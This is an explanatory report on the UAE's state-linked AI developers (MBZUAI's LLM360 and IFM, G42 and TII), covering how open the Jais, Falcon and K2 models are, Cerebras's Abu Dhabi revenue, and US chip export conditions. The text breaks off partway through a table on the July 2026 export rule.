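# LLM360 and the UAE's state-backed AI programme: G42, Jais and Falcon

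## Who builds AI models in the UAE, and how is LLM360 tied to G42?

LLM360, a project begun in December 2023, publishes language models together with the data, code and records from their training. It developed around the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Abu Dhabi's government directly or indirectly backs the country's best-known language models. MBZUAI makes the K2 models and, jointly with the technology company G42, the Arabic-language Jais models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government laboratory, makes Falcon.

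Developers train a language model on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training they save copies of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A base model is the model after the main training on text, before developers tune it to follow instructions or to reason. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its finished parameters. LLM360 set out to produce fully open models, which also come with the training data or the recipe for it, the training code, the logs and the intermediate checkpoints.

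### The institutions and their owners

Abu Dhabi founded MBZUAI in 2019, and the emirate's rulers choose who governs it. In February 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, reconstituted the university's board of trustees, according to MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025). He did so as chairman of the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which sets the emirate's AI policy. The new board's chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, also heads the government agency that advises the UAE's president on strategy. The university's president is Eric Xing, a machine-learning researcher who came from Carnegie Mellon University and had earlier founded Petuum, an American AI company that is also part of LLM360's history.

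G42, founded in 2018, is a private company with ties to the state. Tahnoon chairs it, and its shareholders include Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala and, since 2024, Microsoft. Its group chief executive, Peng Xiao, also sits on Tahnoon's AI council, according to *Peng Xiao*, a biography published by Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, whose board he chairs. He therefore helps make AI policy while running the company. Two G42 units matter for language models: Inception, which develops models and applications, and Core42, which runs cloud and computing services. A model credited to either unit is tied to G42. Jais first appeared in 2023 under Inception's name, and by the following spring MBZUAI was crediting Core42.

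MGX is an investment company that Mubadala and G42 set up in 2024. It funds AI businesses and does not build its own models.

TII belongs to another branch of the same government. It is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body with a name confusingly similar to that of Tahnoon's council. In 2025 Faisal Al Bannai was the research council's secretary general and Najwa Aaraj was TII's chief executive. TII has its own management, its own researchers build Falcon, and it does not share the ties between MBZUAI and G42.

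### What became of LLM360

Petuum launched LLM360 with MBZUAI in response to complaints that developers of "open" models usually published little beyond the final parameters, so outsiders could not study how the models developed during training. According to MBZUAI's blog, LLM360 would release data, checkpoints and measurements from more than 360 points during training, along with all the code. In *New framework for open-source LLMs*, the trade newsletter Middle East AI News also listed the American chip company Cerebras as a partner. The first models were Amber and CrystalCoder.

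The project's largest early model, K2-65B, followed in May 2024. MBZUAI's *Large language model K2-65B launches globally* (2024) presented it as a collaboration with "Petuum and LLM360", as though LLM360 were a separate organisation. The lead developer was Hector Liu, then Petuum's head of engineering. G42 was not credited. TII contributed indirectly, through data it had published. The data list in LLM360's *K2* shows that 47% of the training tokens came from RefinedWeb, a collection of web text that TII had assembled for Falcon.

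By then MBZUAI already had an Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), though sources disagree about when it was founded. According to the newsletter's 2023 report, the university announced IFM before LLM360, and in its May 2024 announcement of K2-65B the university listed the model among the systems developed under IFM. Yet MBZUAI (2026) gives May 2025 as the date of establishment. The name probably came first and the organisation later. On 22 May 2025 MBZUAI (2025) formally launched IFM as a laboratory on three sites, adding one in Sunnyvale, California, to those it had announced in Abu Dhabi and Paris. Hector Liu now directs the Californian laboratory, so at least one central figure moved from Petuum to IFM along with the work.

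The LLM360 name has been fading since. On Hugging Face, the website where developers share models, K2-65B's old LLM360 address now leads to a page headed "IFM/K2", although the sample code on that page still loads "LLM360/K2". The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) still shows LLM360's former description of itself, "an open research lab", below its own description on its account there. When MBZUAI announced the six K2 Horizon models in September 2026, it did not mention LLM360 and called Xing the founder of IFM.

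Others still use the name, but for different things. In a conference biography, Nakov (2025), who chairs MBZUAI's department of natural language processing, lists LLM360 as a model. In September 2026, Middle East AI News referred to both an LLM360 "initiative" within IFM and a "360-open (LLM360) methodology". The newsletter uses AI to help write and edit its articles, so its wording deserves little weight. The most reasonable reading is that IFM has absorbed LLM360's work and that the name now refers to a way of releasing models, not a separate project. IFM seems to have relabelled the work without announcing a merger.

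### People and joint releases

LLM360's ties to G42 therefore now depend on IFM and the university around it. The plainest link is the university's board, where two of MBZUAI's nine trustees are senior G42 people: Xiao, a trustee since before 2025, and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, who joined that year. Middle East AI News noted in *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development* that four of the five members of MGX's board were now trustees of the university. Tom's Hardware, in *AMD CEO Lisa Su joins board of Arabian AI university*, named them as Al Mubarak, Xiao, Edelman and Jassem Al Zaabi. These four men oversee both a university that trains models and a fund that invests in the AI industry, and two of them also run the country's main AI company.

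MBZUAI and G42 also release models together. Besides Jais, these include Nanda, a Hindi and English model whose 87-billion-parameter version came out in December 2025, and K2 Think, a reasoning model released by IFM and G42 in September 2025. Tahnoon praised the two institutions' collaboration on K2 Think in a statement on the president's official website (mohamedbinzayed.ae, *In recognition of Sheikh Khalifas contribution to advancing science and technology*, 2025). He was speaking as head of the AI council, but he also chairs G42.

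Nakov counts himself in the core team at IFM "that developed Jais", Nanda and LLM360, so some of the same researchers worked on both the laboratory's G42 projects and its fully open ones. G42 was not a partner in everything the laboratory did, however. MBZUAI announced K2 Horizon as IFM's work alone, and G42 is involved only in delivering the models, since Core42 operates Compass, one of the services through which customers can reach them.

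### Condor Galaxy

Both institutions buy computers from Cerebras, a California company that makes each of its processors from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips. In July 2023, Cerebras and G42 announced Condor Galaxy, a network of nine supercomputers for training AI. Its planned capacity was 36 exaflops, according to Gulf News' *The Condor Galaxy system will reach a combined AI training capacity*. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, counted here at the low numerical precision that is sufficient for AI training.

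The first machine, in Santa Clara, California, linked 64 Cerebras systems and supplied 4 exaflops. Middle East AI News reported in *Cerebras and G42 begin building CG-2* that G42 soon used it for a 30-billion-parameter Arabic model and for Med42, a medical model from its healthcare group. By March 2024 the partners had two machines running with a combined 8 exaflops, and Cerebras (2024) announced a third that would supply 8 exaflops on its own by using newer processors. Circuit's *Chipping Away* (2024) gives the third machine's location as Dallas.

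After that the pace slowed. Middle East AI News' *G42, India finalise commercial framework for Condor Galaxy* reported that in May 2026 the network had 20 exaflops at four American sites, a little over half of the original plan, with four more systems to come, one of them in France. It also reported a further agreement that month, under which G42 will install and operate an 8-exaflop machine in India alongside the Indian government's computing centre, and the data will stay under Indian jurisdiction.

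LLM360 trained CrystalCoder on the first Condor Galaxy machine, which was Cerebras's part in the original partnership. It trained its main model, K2-65B, on 1.4 trillion tokens using 480 Nvidia A100 chips rented in Nvidia's own cloud. Any hold G42 had over the project in 2024 therefore did not come from owning the only available computers.

### Cerebras's Abu Dhabi customers

The best public figures on money come from an American company, Cerebras. When it went public in May 2026, US securities law required it to disclose its largest customers, and Cerebras (2026) reported in its prospectus that it depended very heavily on two buyers from the same city.

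| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras's total revenue | $290.3 million | $510.0 million |
| Share from G42 | 85% | 24% |
| Share from MBZUAI | under 10% | 62% |
| Revenue billed in the United States | $282.7 million | $187.6 million |
| Revenue billed in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | $7.6 million | $322.2 million |

G42's purchases fell from about $247 million to about $122 million, while MBZUAI's rose to about $316 million. The two supplied 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, about the same share as G42 alone had supplied the year before. Cerebras had gained a second large customer without becoming much less dependent on Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI, for its part, was now a major buyer rather than a junior partner borrowing time on a company's supercomputer. The form of the purchases also changed. Cerebras attributes most of the growth in its hardware sales to MBZUAI's demand for machines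 on the university's own premises, and the jump in billing outside the United States is consistent with that.

In the prospectus, Cerebras also classes the two customers, G42 and MBZUAI, as "related parties with respect to each other" under American accounting rules, which is the closest thing to an official statement on how they are connected. Those rules treat two organisations as related if they are under common control or if one can significantly influence the other's management. The classification therefore confirms that the two are not independent, but it does not show whether G42 influences MBZUAI or both answer to the same government.

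In May 2024 G42, a Cerebras customer, agreed to buy about 22.9 million of the company's shares for $335 million, with an option to buy more at a discount if it spent at least another $500 million on Cerebras products. The purchase needed clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign stakes in American companies on security grounds. In September 2024 the companies changed the deal to non-voting shares. The committee let them withdraw their application in March 2025, after they had agreed in principle to rewrite the terms. The purchase did not close by its deadline of 15 April, so both it and the option lapsed.

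G42 ended up with a smaller stake. Cerebras issued it warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, in December 2025 and April 2026. G42 used both in full and received about 3.5 million non-voting shares at one cent each. These shares were worth roughly $650 million at the offering price and made up about 1.6% of the company. G42 is not listed among the holders of more than 5%. Some other Abu Dhabi money is invested in Cerebras through funds of the investment firm Alpha Wave, which together held 6.5% before the offering. Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment manager, co-owns the general partner of the largest of those funds.

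Cerebras's dependence on its two Abu Dhabi customers is probably shrinking. OpenAI has signed a contract worth more than $20 billion to buy computing from Cerebras as a service. In the third quarter of 2026, sales of cloud and other services reached $142 million, while hardware sales fell to $69 million from $97 million a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Those figures do not show the two customers' shares, but MBZUAI's big orders had appeared in hardware sales.

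### Does G42 influence the research?

G42 is certainly able to influence what IFM works on next, and it probably does. Its chief executive and general counsel help govern the university, and some of the researchers behind LLM360 have also built models with G42. G42 and IFM clearly decided together to build K2 Think.

Having the means does not show that anyone has used them, though. Trustees approve budgets and senior appointments, but they do not normally choose training data or decide which checkpoints to publish. The commitment to full openness came from Petuum and MBZUAI, and it has continued since more G42 people joined the board. K2 Horizon came out with its training data nineteen months after Tahnoon's reshuffle.

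It is hard to tell whether G42 steers MBZUAI, because nearly every tie between them also involves Abu Dhabi's rulers. Tahnoon appoints the university's trustees and chairs G42. The two institutions would be expected to act in line with each other whether G42 steered the university or both took direction from the rulers. Distinguishing the two would take something like a contract that let G42 veto a release, or a dataset that IFM had withheld at the company's request, and none of the known ties is of that kind. Full openness helps only in part. Anyone can examine what went into K2-65B, including the proportions of the data, but the published files cannot show which projects the laboratory never started or who decided that.

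## How do Jais, Falcon and K2 differ, and how open is each?

K2 is the only one of the three Emirati model families that outsiders could, in principle, rebuild. Jais and Falcon are only open-weight, because their developers withhold most of the training data and code. The difference partly reflects each family's purpose. Jais was built to work well in Arabic, Falcon is a general-purpose family that added Arabic later, and LLM360 made K2 so that researchers could study how a large model develops.

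### Jais

MBZUAI, Inception and Cerebras released the first Jais model, with 13 billion parameters, in August 2023. Their main problem was a shortage of Arabic text. According to Inception's *Jais-13b*, they had 72 billion Arabic tokens, some of them machine translations of English books and Wikipedia articles. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 260 billion for one this size. They went through the Arabic text about 1.6 times, for a total of 116 billion tokens, and added 279 billion tokens of English and computer code.

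Some of what a model learns from English text carries over to Arabic, because much of what it learns, such as facts or how to reason through a problem, does not depend on the language of the text. The technical report *Jais 2* (2026) describes the developers' later test of the language balance on a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Raising the Arabic share from 28% to 80% for the last tenth of training lifted the average Arabic score only from 42.5 to 43.0. A mix with 20% Arabic and more mathematics scored 42.7.

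A model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can read and write, also affects how efficiently it handles Arabic. A list drawn mainly from English has few Arabic entries, so the model must split Arabic words into small fragments. Each fragment uses computation and space in the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Inception's *Jais Family Model Card* reports that adding 32,000 Arabic tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, made the model more than three times as efficient at handling Arabic.

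The Jais family of 2024 has 20 models with between 590 million and 70 billion parameters. Ten are base models and ten are chat versions of them. Seven of the base models were trained from scratch and three were adapted from Llama 2. For the adapted models, the developers used the English tokens found in both vocabularies to map Jais's internal representations of tokens onto Llama's, then applied the same mapping to the Arabic tokens.

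The 70B Jais model adapted from Llama 2 scored 51.5 on average in Arabic, against 49.7 for the best 30B base model trained from scratch. It also needed a little under 60% as much computing, because Meta had already done the initial training. But adapting Llama 2 meant depending on Meta. Inception releases the whole Jais family under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell a work if they keep its notices. Meta's licence covers Llama 2 and anything derived from it, so Apache 2.0 alone probably does not determine the terms for the adapted models.

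Jais 2, released in December 2025 in 8B and 70B versions, removed that dependence because its developers trained both versions from scratch. They used Cerebras machines in the first two Condor Galaxy supercomputers, and Nvidia chips only for a final round of reinforcement learning. Both versions are transformers, the standard design for language models, with an Arabic-centred vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens.

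MBZUAI (2025) advertised "the largest Arabic-first dataset ever assembled". The Arabic part is large, at 624 billion tokens, but makes up only 28% of the main training mix. The curated text in 17 dialects is about 600 million tokens, a thousandth of the Arabic, so the model probably learned much of its dialect skill from ordinary web text and later tuning.

The evidence on Jais 2's quality is mixed. Inception's *Jais-2-8B-Chat* reports that the 8B model scored 58.6 on AraGen, a test of Arabic writing and answers that Inception itself devised, while the best rival of similar size scored 53.2. On the Arabic version of IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, Jais 2 scored 58.2. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose Chinese model, scored 58.7, and an Arabic model from the Canadian company Cohere scored 62.4.

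Only the weights of Jais 2 are open. Its technical report describes the training in detail but labels the three English web collections that the developers compared "Corpus 1", "Corpus 2" and "Corpus 3", so readers cannot tell which English text the model learned from.

### Falcon

TII's Falcon 40B was among the most prominent open-weight models of 2023. TII trained it on about a trillion tokens, mostly from RefinedWeb, and released it under Apache 2.0.

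Falcon-H1, which followed in May 2025 with up to 34 billion parameters, has a different design that uses two methods side by side in each layer and combines their results. The first, used in ordinary transformers, compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The second, Mamba, keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the work, but the summary can lose details. The combination is meant to handle long texts with less computation while keeping the transformer's exact recall.

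Falcon-H1 was weak in Arabic. In Inception's IFEval comparison of 14 models, Falcon-H1-7B had the highest English score, 77.1, but scored only 31.9 in Arabic, ahead of just two older Jais models. Inception was testing a competitor's model, but the gap is too wide for bias to explain much of it. In January 2026 TII released Falcon-H1 Arabic and Falcon H1R 7B, a small reasoning model. Falcon-Emirati followed in October.

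TII releases the newer Falcon models under its own Falcon LLM License, which is based on Apache 2.0. It allows free commercial use, modification and redistribution, as Apache 2.0 does, but also requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy that forbids certain uses, including unlawful use and harassment. Inception also tells users in the Jais model cards not to spread hate speech or misinformation, but the accompanying Apache licence contains no such condition.

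The European Open Source AI Index's *Falcon* entry classes TII's licence as "not an open license". The Index, a public database supported by the Dutch Research Council, checks models on 14 points. In September 2025 it found Falcon-H1-34B's weights available and its hardware described, but no training code and only "a small sample" of the data. That sample is the public part of RefinedWeb, which was still large enough for LLM360 to draw some 660 billion tokens of K2-65B's training data from it. The Index's account of the data relies on documentation for the first Falcon models, so it reveals little about Falcon-H1's training data.

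### K2

LLM360 built K2-65B to show that a fully open model could match a well-known open-weight one, and chose Llama 2 70B as the main target. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that K2-65B matched Llama 2 70B on standard tests and beat it in mathematics, coding and medicine, with about 35% less computing. A simple formula confirms the saving: training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters.

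- K2-65B: 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.5 × 10²³ operations
- Llama 2 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

The first figure is 65% of the second, a saving of 35%. It leaves out a shorter second stage, in which LLM360 used another 69 billion tokens to lengthen the context window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. With that stage included, the saving is about 32%. Llama 2 was already an old model to compare against, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 3 performed better.

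K2-V2 followed in December 2025 with 70 billion parameters. According to the technical report *K2-V2* (2025), IFM trained it on about 12 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that took around nine times as much computing as K2-65B. IFM meant it as a base for reasoning models and built its vocabulary for both English and Arabic. In IFM's own tests, it beat Qwen2.5-72B and came close to the much larger Qwen3-235B.

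K2 Horizon, released on 3 September 2026, is a set of six models. Four use all their parameters for every token. The two largest by total size are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters and use only a few of them for each token. The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Main training tokens | Intended use |
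|---|---|---|---|
| 375B-A23B | 23B of 375B | 15.1 trillion | Servers |
| 36B-A4B | 4B of 36B | 22 trillion | An organisation's own machines |
| 32B | all | 22 trillion | An organisation's own machines |
| 7B | all | 22 trillion | Personal computers |
| 3.7B | all | 22 trillion | Personal computers |
| 0.9B | all | 5.0 trillion | Phones and other small devices |

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only active parameters. The flagship's main training therefore took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, half as many as the 32B model's and about 40% of K2-V2's. To run the model, though, a computer has to hold all 375 billion parameters in memory. The weights fill 758 gigabytes, and IFM recommends a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

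K2-V2's main training relied mostly on text written by people, whereas about 10 trillion of Horizon's tokens are synthetic, or generated by software. After the main training, IFM used reinforcement learning to make five specialist versions of the flagship, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then merged their parameters into one model.

IFM's 36B model also extends the mixture-of-experts idea to attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens. The *K2-Horizon* report shows that it scores within a few points of the 32B model on every test, with a seventh of the active parameters. However, IFM's *K2-Horizon-32B-Stage1-FP8* shows that the 32B model itself trailed the smaller Qwen3.8-27B on eight of nine tests at launch, although IFM had not yet finished training it. The 7B model did much better against its rivals. IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF*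 reports a score of 70.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, compared with 50.8% for the larger Qwen3.5-9B.

### The flagship's scores

IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* compares the flagship with four open-weight and three closed models. All the scores below are percentages.

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | Best open-weight rival | Best closed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 (GLM 5.2) | 71.6 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
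| tau3-Banking (customer service) | 34.0 | 34.6 (GLM 5.2) | 37.3 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 70.2 | 77.9 (GLM 5.2) | 80.9 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| SWE Bench Pro (software engineering) | 42.6 | 46.7 (GLM 5.2) | 48.8 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 87.3 | 92.9 (MiniMax-M3) | 91.1 (Luna and Sonnet 5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 (GLM 5.2) | 41.3 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
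| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 (GLM 5.2) | 22.9 (GPT-5.6 Terra) |

K2 Horizon is strongest at using tools to carry out tasks and weakest at hard science. Among the five open-weight models on its model card, it came first or second on eight of the twelve agentic and coding tests, usually behind GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with twice as many parameters. That is a good result for its size. The comparison with closed models is less informative because the card omits GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI presented the day K2 Horizon came out.

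IFM took its rivals' scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis where it could and otherwise ran the tests itself. Artificial Analysis also tested the flagship on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The model scored 47, which is 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). That supports IFM's claim of a large improvement, though a single combined score cannot confirm the results on each test.

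### From announcement to release

IFM announced more than it had published. Eric Xing told Reuters on launch day that the release included the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). Bayoumi's *«جامعة محمد بن زايد» تطلق 6 نماذج ذكاء اصطناعي للعالم* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, likewise described all six models as fully open.

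Only the 7B model's card, the description that accompanies the download, matched the announcement. According to the flagship's card, IFM had released the final checkpoint, but "intermediate checkpoints, along with the data and the training code, will be released". The 32B card listed all of these as still to come, including the final checkpoint. The 7B card was at least partly wrong. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *K2 Horizon* that he tried the links to the main and mid-training datasets on 4 September and got an error that meant access was restricted. Neither dataset was on IFM's public list.

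By November most of the missing material had appeared. The *K2-Horizon* report links to 380 checkpoints, logs from 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data. The flagship accounts for 68 of the checkpoints and eight of the runs. IFM compiled this inventory itself, but others can easily check it through the links.

Between the main training and the final tuning, IFM trained the larger models on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more selective text. The launch cards had linked to a dataset for that stage, but the November inventory does not include one. It instead includes the software that produced the data for this stage and for the final tuning, which others can use to generate their own data. That satisfies LLM360's definition of a fully open model, but the software is a weak substitute for the data because running it again is unlikely to produce exactly the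 same text. K2-V2 was more open in this respect, because IFM published its datasets for both stages.

### What each developer publishes

The table shows the latest Jais generation, the Falcon model that the Index examined, and all three K2 generations, with Horizon as it stood in November 2026.

| | Jais 2 | Falcon-H1 | K2-65B | K2-V2 | K2 Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
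| Training data | Described only | Sample of RefinedWeb | Exact sequence used | Yes, all stages | Main training; recipes for later stages |
| Training code | Not in the release | None found | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Not in the release | Not checked by the Index | 140 of 380 | Yes | 380 across six models |
| Training logs | Not in the release | Not checked by the Index | Yes | Yes | Yes |
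| Licence for weights | Apache 2.0 (8B card) | Falcon LLM License | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

LLM360 did not release most of K2-65B's checkpoints because each is larger than 100 gigabytes and it lacked the storage. It did publish the training data in the order it was used, divided to match the checkpoints. Researchers can therefore find out which data the model was trained on between one checkpoint and the next, which is not possible with Jais or Falcon.

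The Index broadly confirms K2's openness, though its April 2026 version covers LLM360's K2 Think V2, a reasoning model built on K2-V2, rather than Horizon. It lists the weights, data and code as available and describes the licensing as "code and models under Apache 2, datasets complicated".

Developers who openly release web text can license their own selection and arrangement of the material, but not the works inside it. Liu and colleagues say the licence for K2-65B's data covers the collection and not its contents. The sample they print from the books section is a publisher's copyright page from 2002, which ends with "All rights reserved".

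## What has the United States asked for in return for AI chips?

Models the size of Jais 2 and K2 Horizon need chips that the UAE does not make. G42 at first avoided the problem by training Jais in the United States, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted. Installing such chips in Abu Dhabi requires the US government's consent, and the US has asked for more in return over time. In 2023 American officials wanted G42 to drop its Chinese suppliers. By 2026 they also expected to monitor its data centres, and G42 had until 6 April 2027 to become a US company or apply again for access.

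### How a chip licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, sorts goods into categories and countries into groups. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on both. The leading AI chips and the servers containing them belong to a category called advanced computing items. An exporter applying for a licence tells BIS what it wants to ship, who will receive it and who will use it. BIS can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. The licence requirement also covers later transfers within the same country, so a buyer in Abu Dhabi would need a licence to pass its servers on to someone else in the UAE.

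The UAE came under these controls in 2023. That August, Nvidia disclosed that the US government required licences to export some of its A100 and H100 chips to certain customers and regions, including Middle Eastern countries it did not name, according to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips*. In October, BIS issued a broader rule, which the law firm Gibson Dunn said would take effect on 17 November. The rule covered countries with a heightened risk of diversion to China, and *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, gave the UAE as an example. BIS defined this group using existing country lists, and the UAE was included because it was on a list concerning missile technology.

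### G42's Chinese ties

American officials were also worried about G42. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that they had warned the company and Emirati intelligence that China might be using G42 for espionage. *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) described the business ties behind the warning. Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions, had supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment. G42 also had ties to the Chinese genomics company BGI and owned $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent. In December Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said the company would phase out purchases from Huawei because it had to choose between the United States and China.

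That did not satisfy Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China. In January 2024 he asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that face special restrictions on receiving American goods. Gallagher linked Xiao to a network of companies that "materially support" China's military, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024). He based this on documents that the committee's announcement does not reproduce. In the letter, hosted by The Cipher Brief (2024), he also raised the concern that G42's Chinese affiliates could get hold of American hardware sold to G42. Two and a half years later, BIS instead put G42 on a list of approved buyers.

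G42 denied the New York Times report and said that its strategy since 2022 had been not to engage with Chinese companies. In February 2024 Xiao said that G42 had sold all its investments in China, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024).

The claim about 2022 is hard to believe, because that year G42 launched 42X, a $10 billion technology fund headquartered in Shanghai. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, relayed a Bloomberg report that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment manager, later took over 42X from a G42 subsidiary. 42X held stakes in ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Axios, also citing Bloomberg, reported that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon had taken over G42's Chinese investments. The divestment therefore removed the shares from G42 but apparently left them under the influence of Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42.

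### Microsoft's $1.5 billion

In April 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would buy a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it is a contract between the two companies. They wrote it in consultation with both governments, and each company gives security assurances to its own. In a later account, Microsoft says that both companies must meet or exceed US standards in these areas:

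- cybersecurity and the physical security of sites
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- checks on who their customers are

Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese companies train AI models with it (*Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, Free Malaysia Today, 2024). They also said that if G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize assets in many countries. GZERO Media reported that G42 also agreed to remove Chinese products and technology, and Axios specified Huawei's hardware.

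In May 2024 the safeguards were still secret. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, complained that Congress had not had a full briefing and doubted that the protections against Chinese espionage were adequate. Microsoft says it consulted members and staff of both parties while drafting the agreement and changed it in response to their suggestions. Enforcement is a harder problem, because Microsoft has to police a company that it partly owns and that buys its cloud services. But a serious breach would endanger Microsoft's own chip licences, which gives it a strong reason to enforce the terms.

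Microsoft still needed those licences, and in September 2024 BIS approved one for a facility the company operates in the UAE. According to Axios's sources, Microsoft had to deny access to anyone on the Entity List and to personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, including people physically in China and employees of any organisation headquartered there. The conditions also barred anyone from using the chips to train models for people from those countries. The ban on access by people in China presumably covers remote use as well as visits.

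In November 2025 Microsoft put its total UAE spending for 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion. It expected to have spent just over $7.3 billion by the end of 2025: $1.5 billion on its stake in G42, more than $4.6 billion on data centres and more than $1.2 billion on operating and sales costs. Under licences from the Biden administration, it had brought in chips equivalent to 21,500 A100s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s, which would nearly quadruple the total. These are GB300s, which are much faster than A100s, so Microsoft will ship far fewer than 60,400 physical chips.

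### The 2025 framework and the Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation in AI. Its centrepiece is a planned data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could draw 5 gigawatts of electricity. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that G42 itself could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100 chips over the life of the deal.

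American companies were to be the main users of the computing power from G42's site. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* reports that American customers would both use and sell it. That arrangement gives Washington some extra protection, since American companies would decide who used much of the hardware.

The first approvals went to American companies. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that the administration had left out G42, which responded that it could safely house and own the chips. Smith described Microsoft's licence as a first step towards Emirati access, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*. G42 announced its own approval on 20 November in a press release carried by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. The technology news site TNW reported in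 *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* that the approval covered 35,000 GB300-class systems. The wider partnership permits up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year.

G42 had to accept monitoring in return for American chips. In February 2026 it announced a framework for tightly controlling them in its data centres, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that month that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", which American officials would use to check that nobody was breaching export rules through G42's clusters in the UAE. The system's value will depend on how well it identifies the people behind each account, because a Chinese customer could rent capacity through a company registered elsewhere.

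Much less capacity has been built than announced. The most reliable figure for hardware already in the country is Microsoft's 21,500 A100 equivalents, as of November 2025. In January 2026, Xiao forecast that the first deliveries for Stargate UAE would bring 200 megawatts online, a fifth of the cluster and 4% of the campus. The campus's remaining 4.8 gigawatts were further off, and Iran has since threatened the Stargate site.

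### The rule of July 2026

BIS changed the UAE's status in a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*). It cited the two countries' military partnership, the UAE's investments in America and its help in Operation Epic Fury. Reuters also connected the change with the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

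BIS took the UAE off the missile-technology list and moved it to a group of favoured countries. This would have ended the general licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS now enforces it only for less favoured countries and for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. BIS therefore wrote a separate requirement for the UAE, under which exporters still need a licence to send advanced computing items there unless the final recipient and every end user are approved entities.

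The rule affects five buyers differently.

| Buyer | Can it receive AI chips without a licence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
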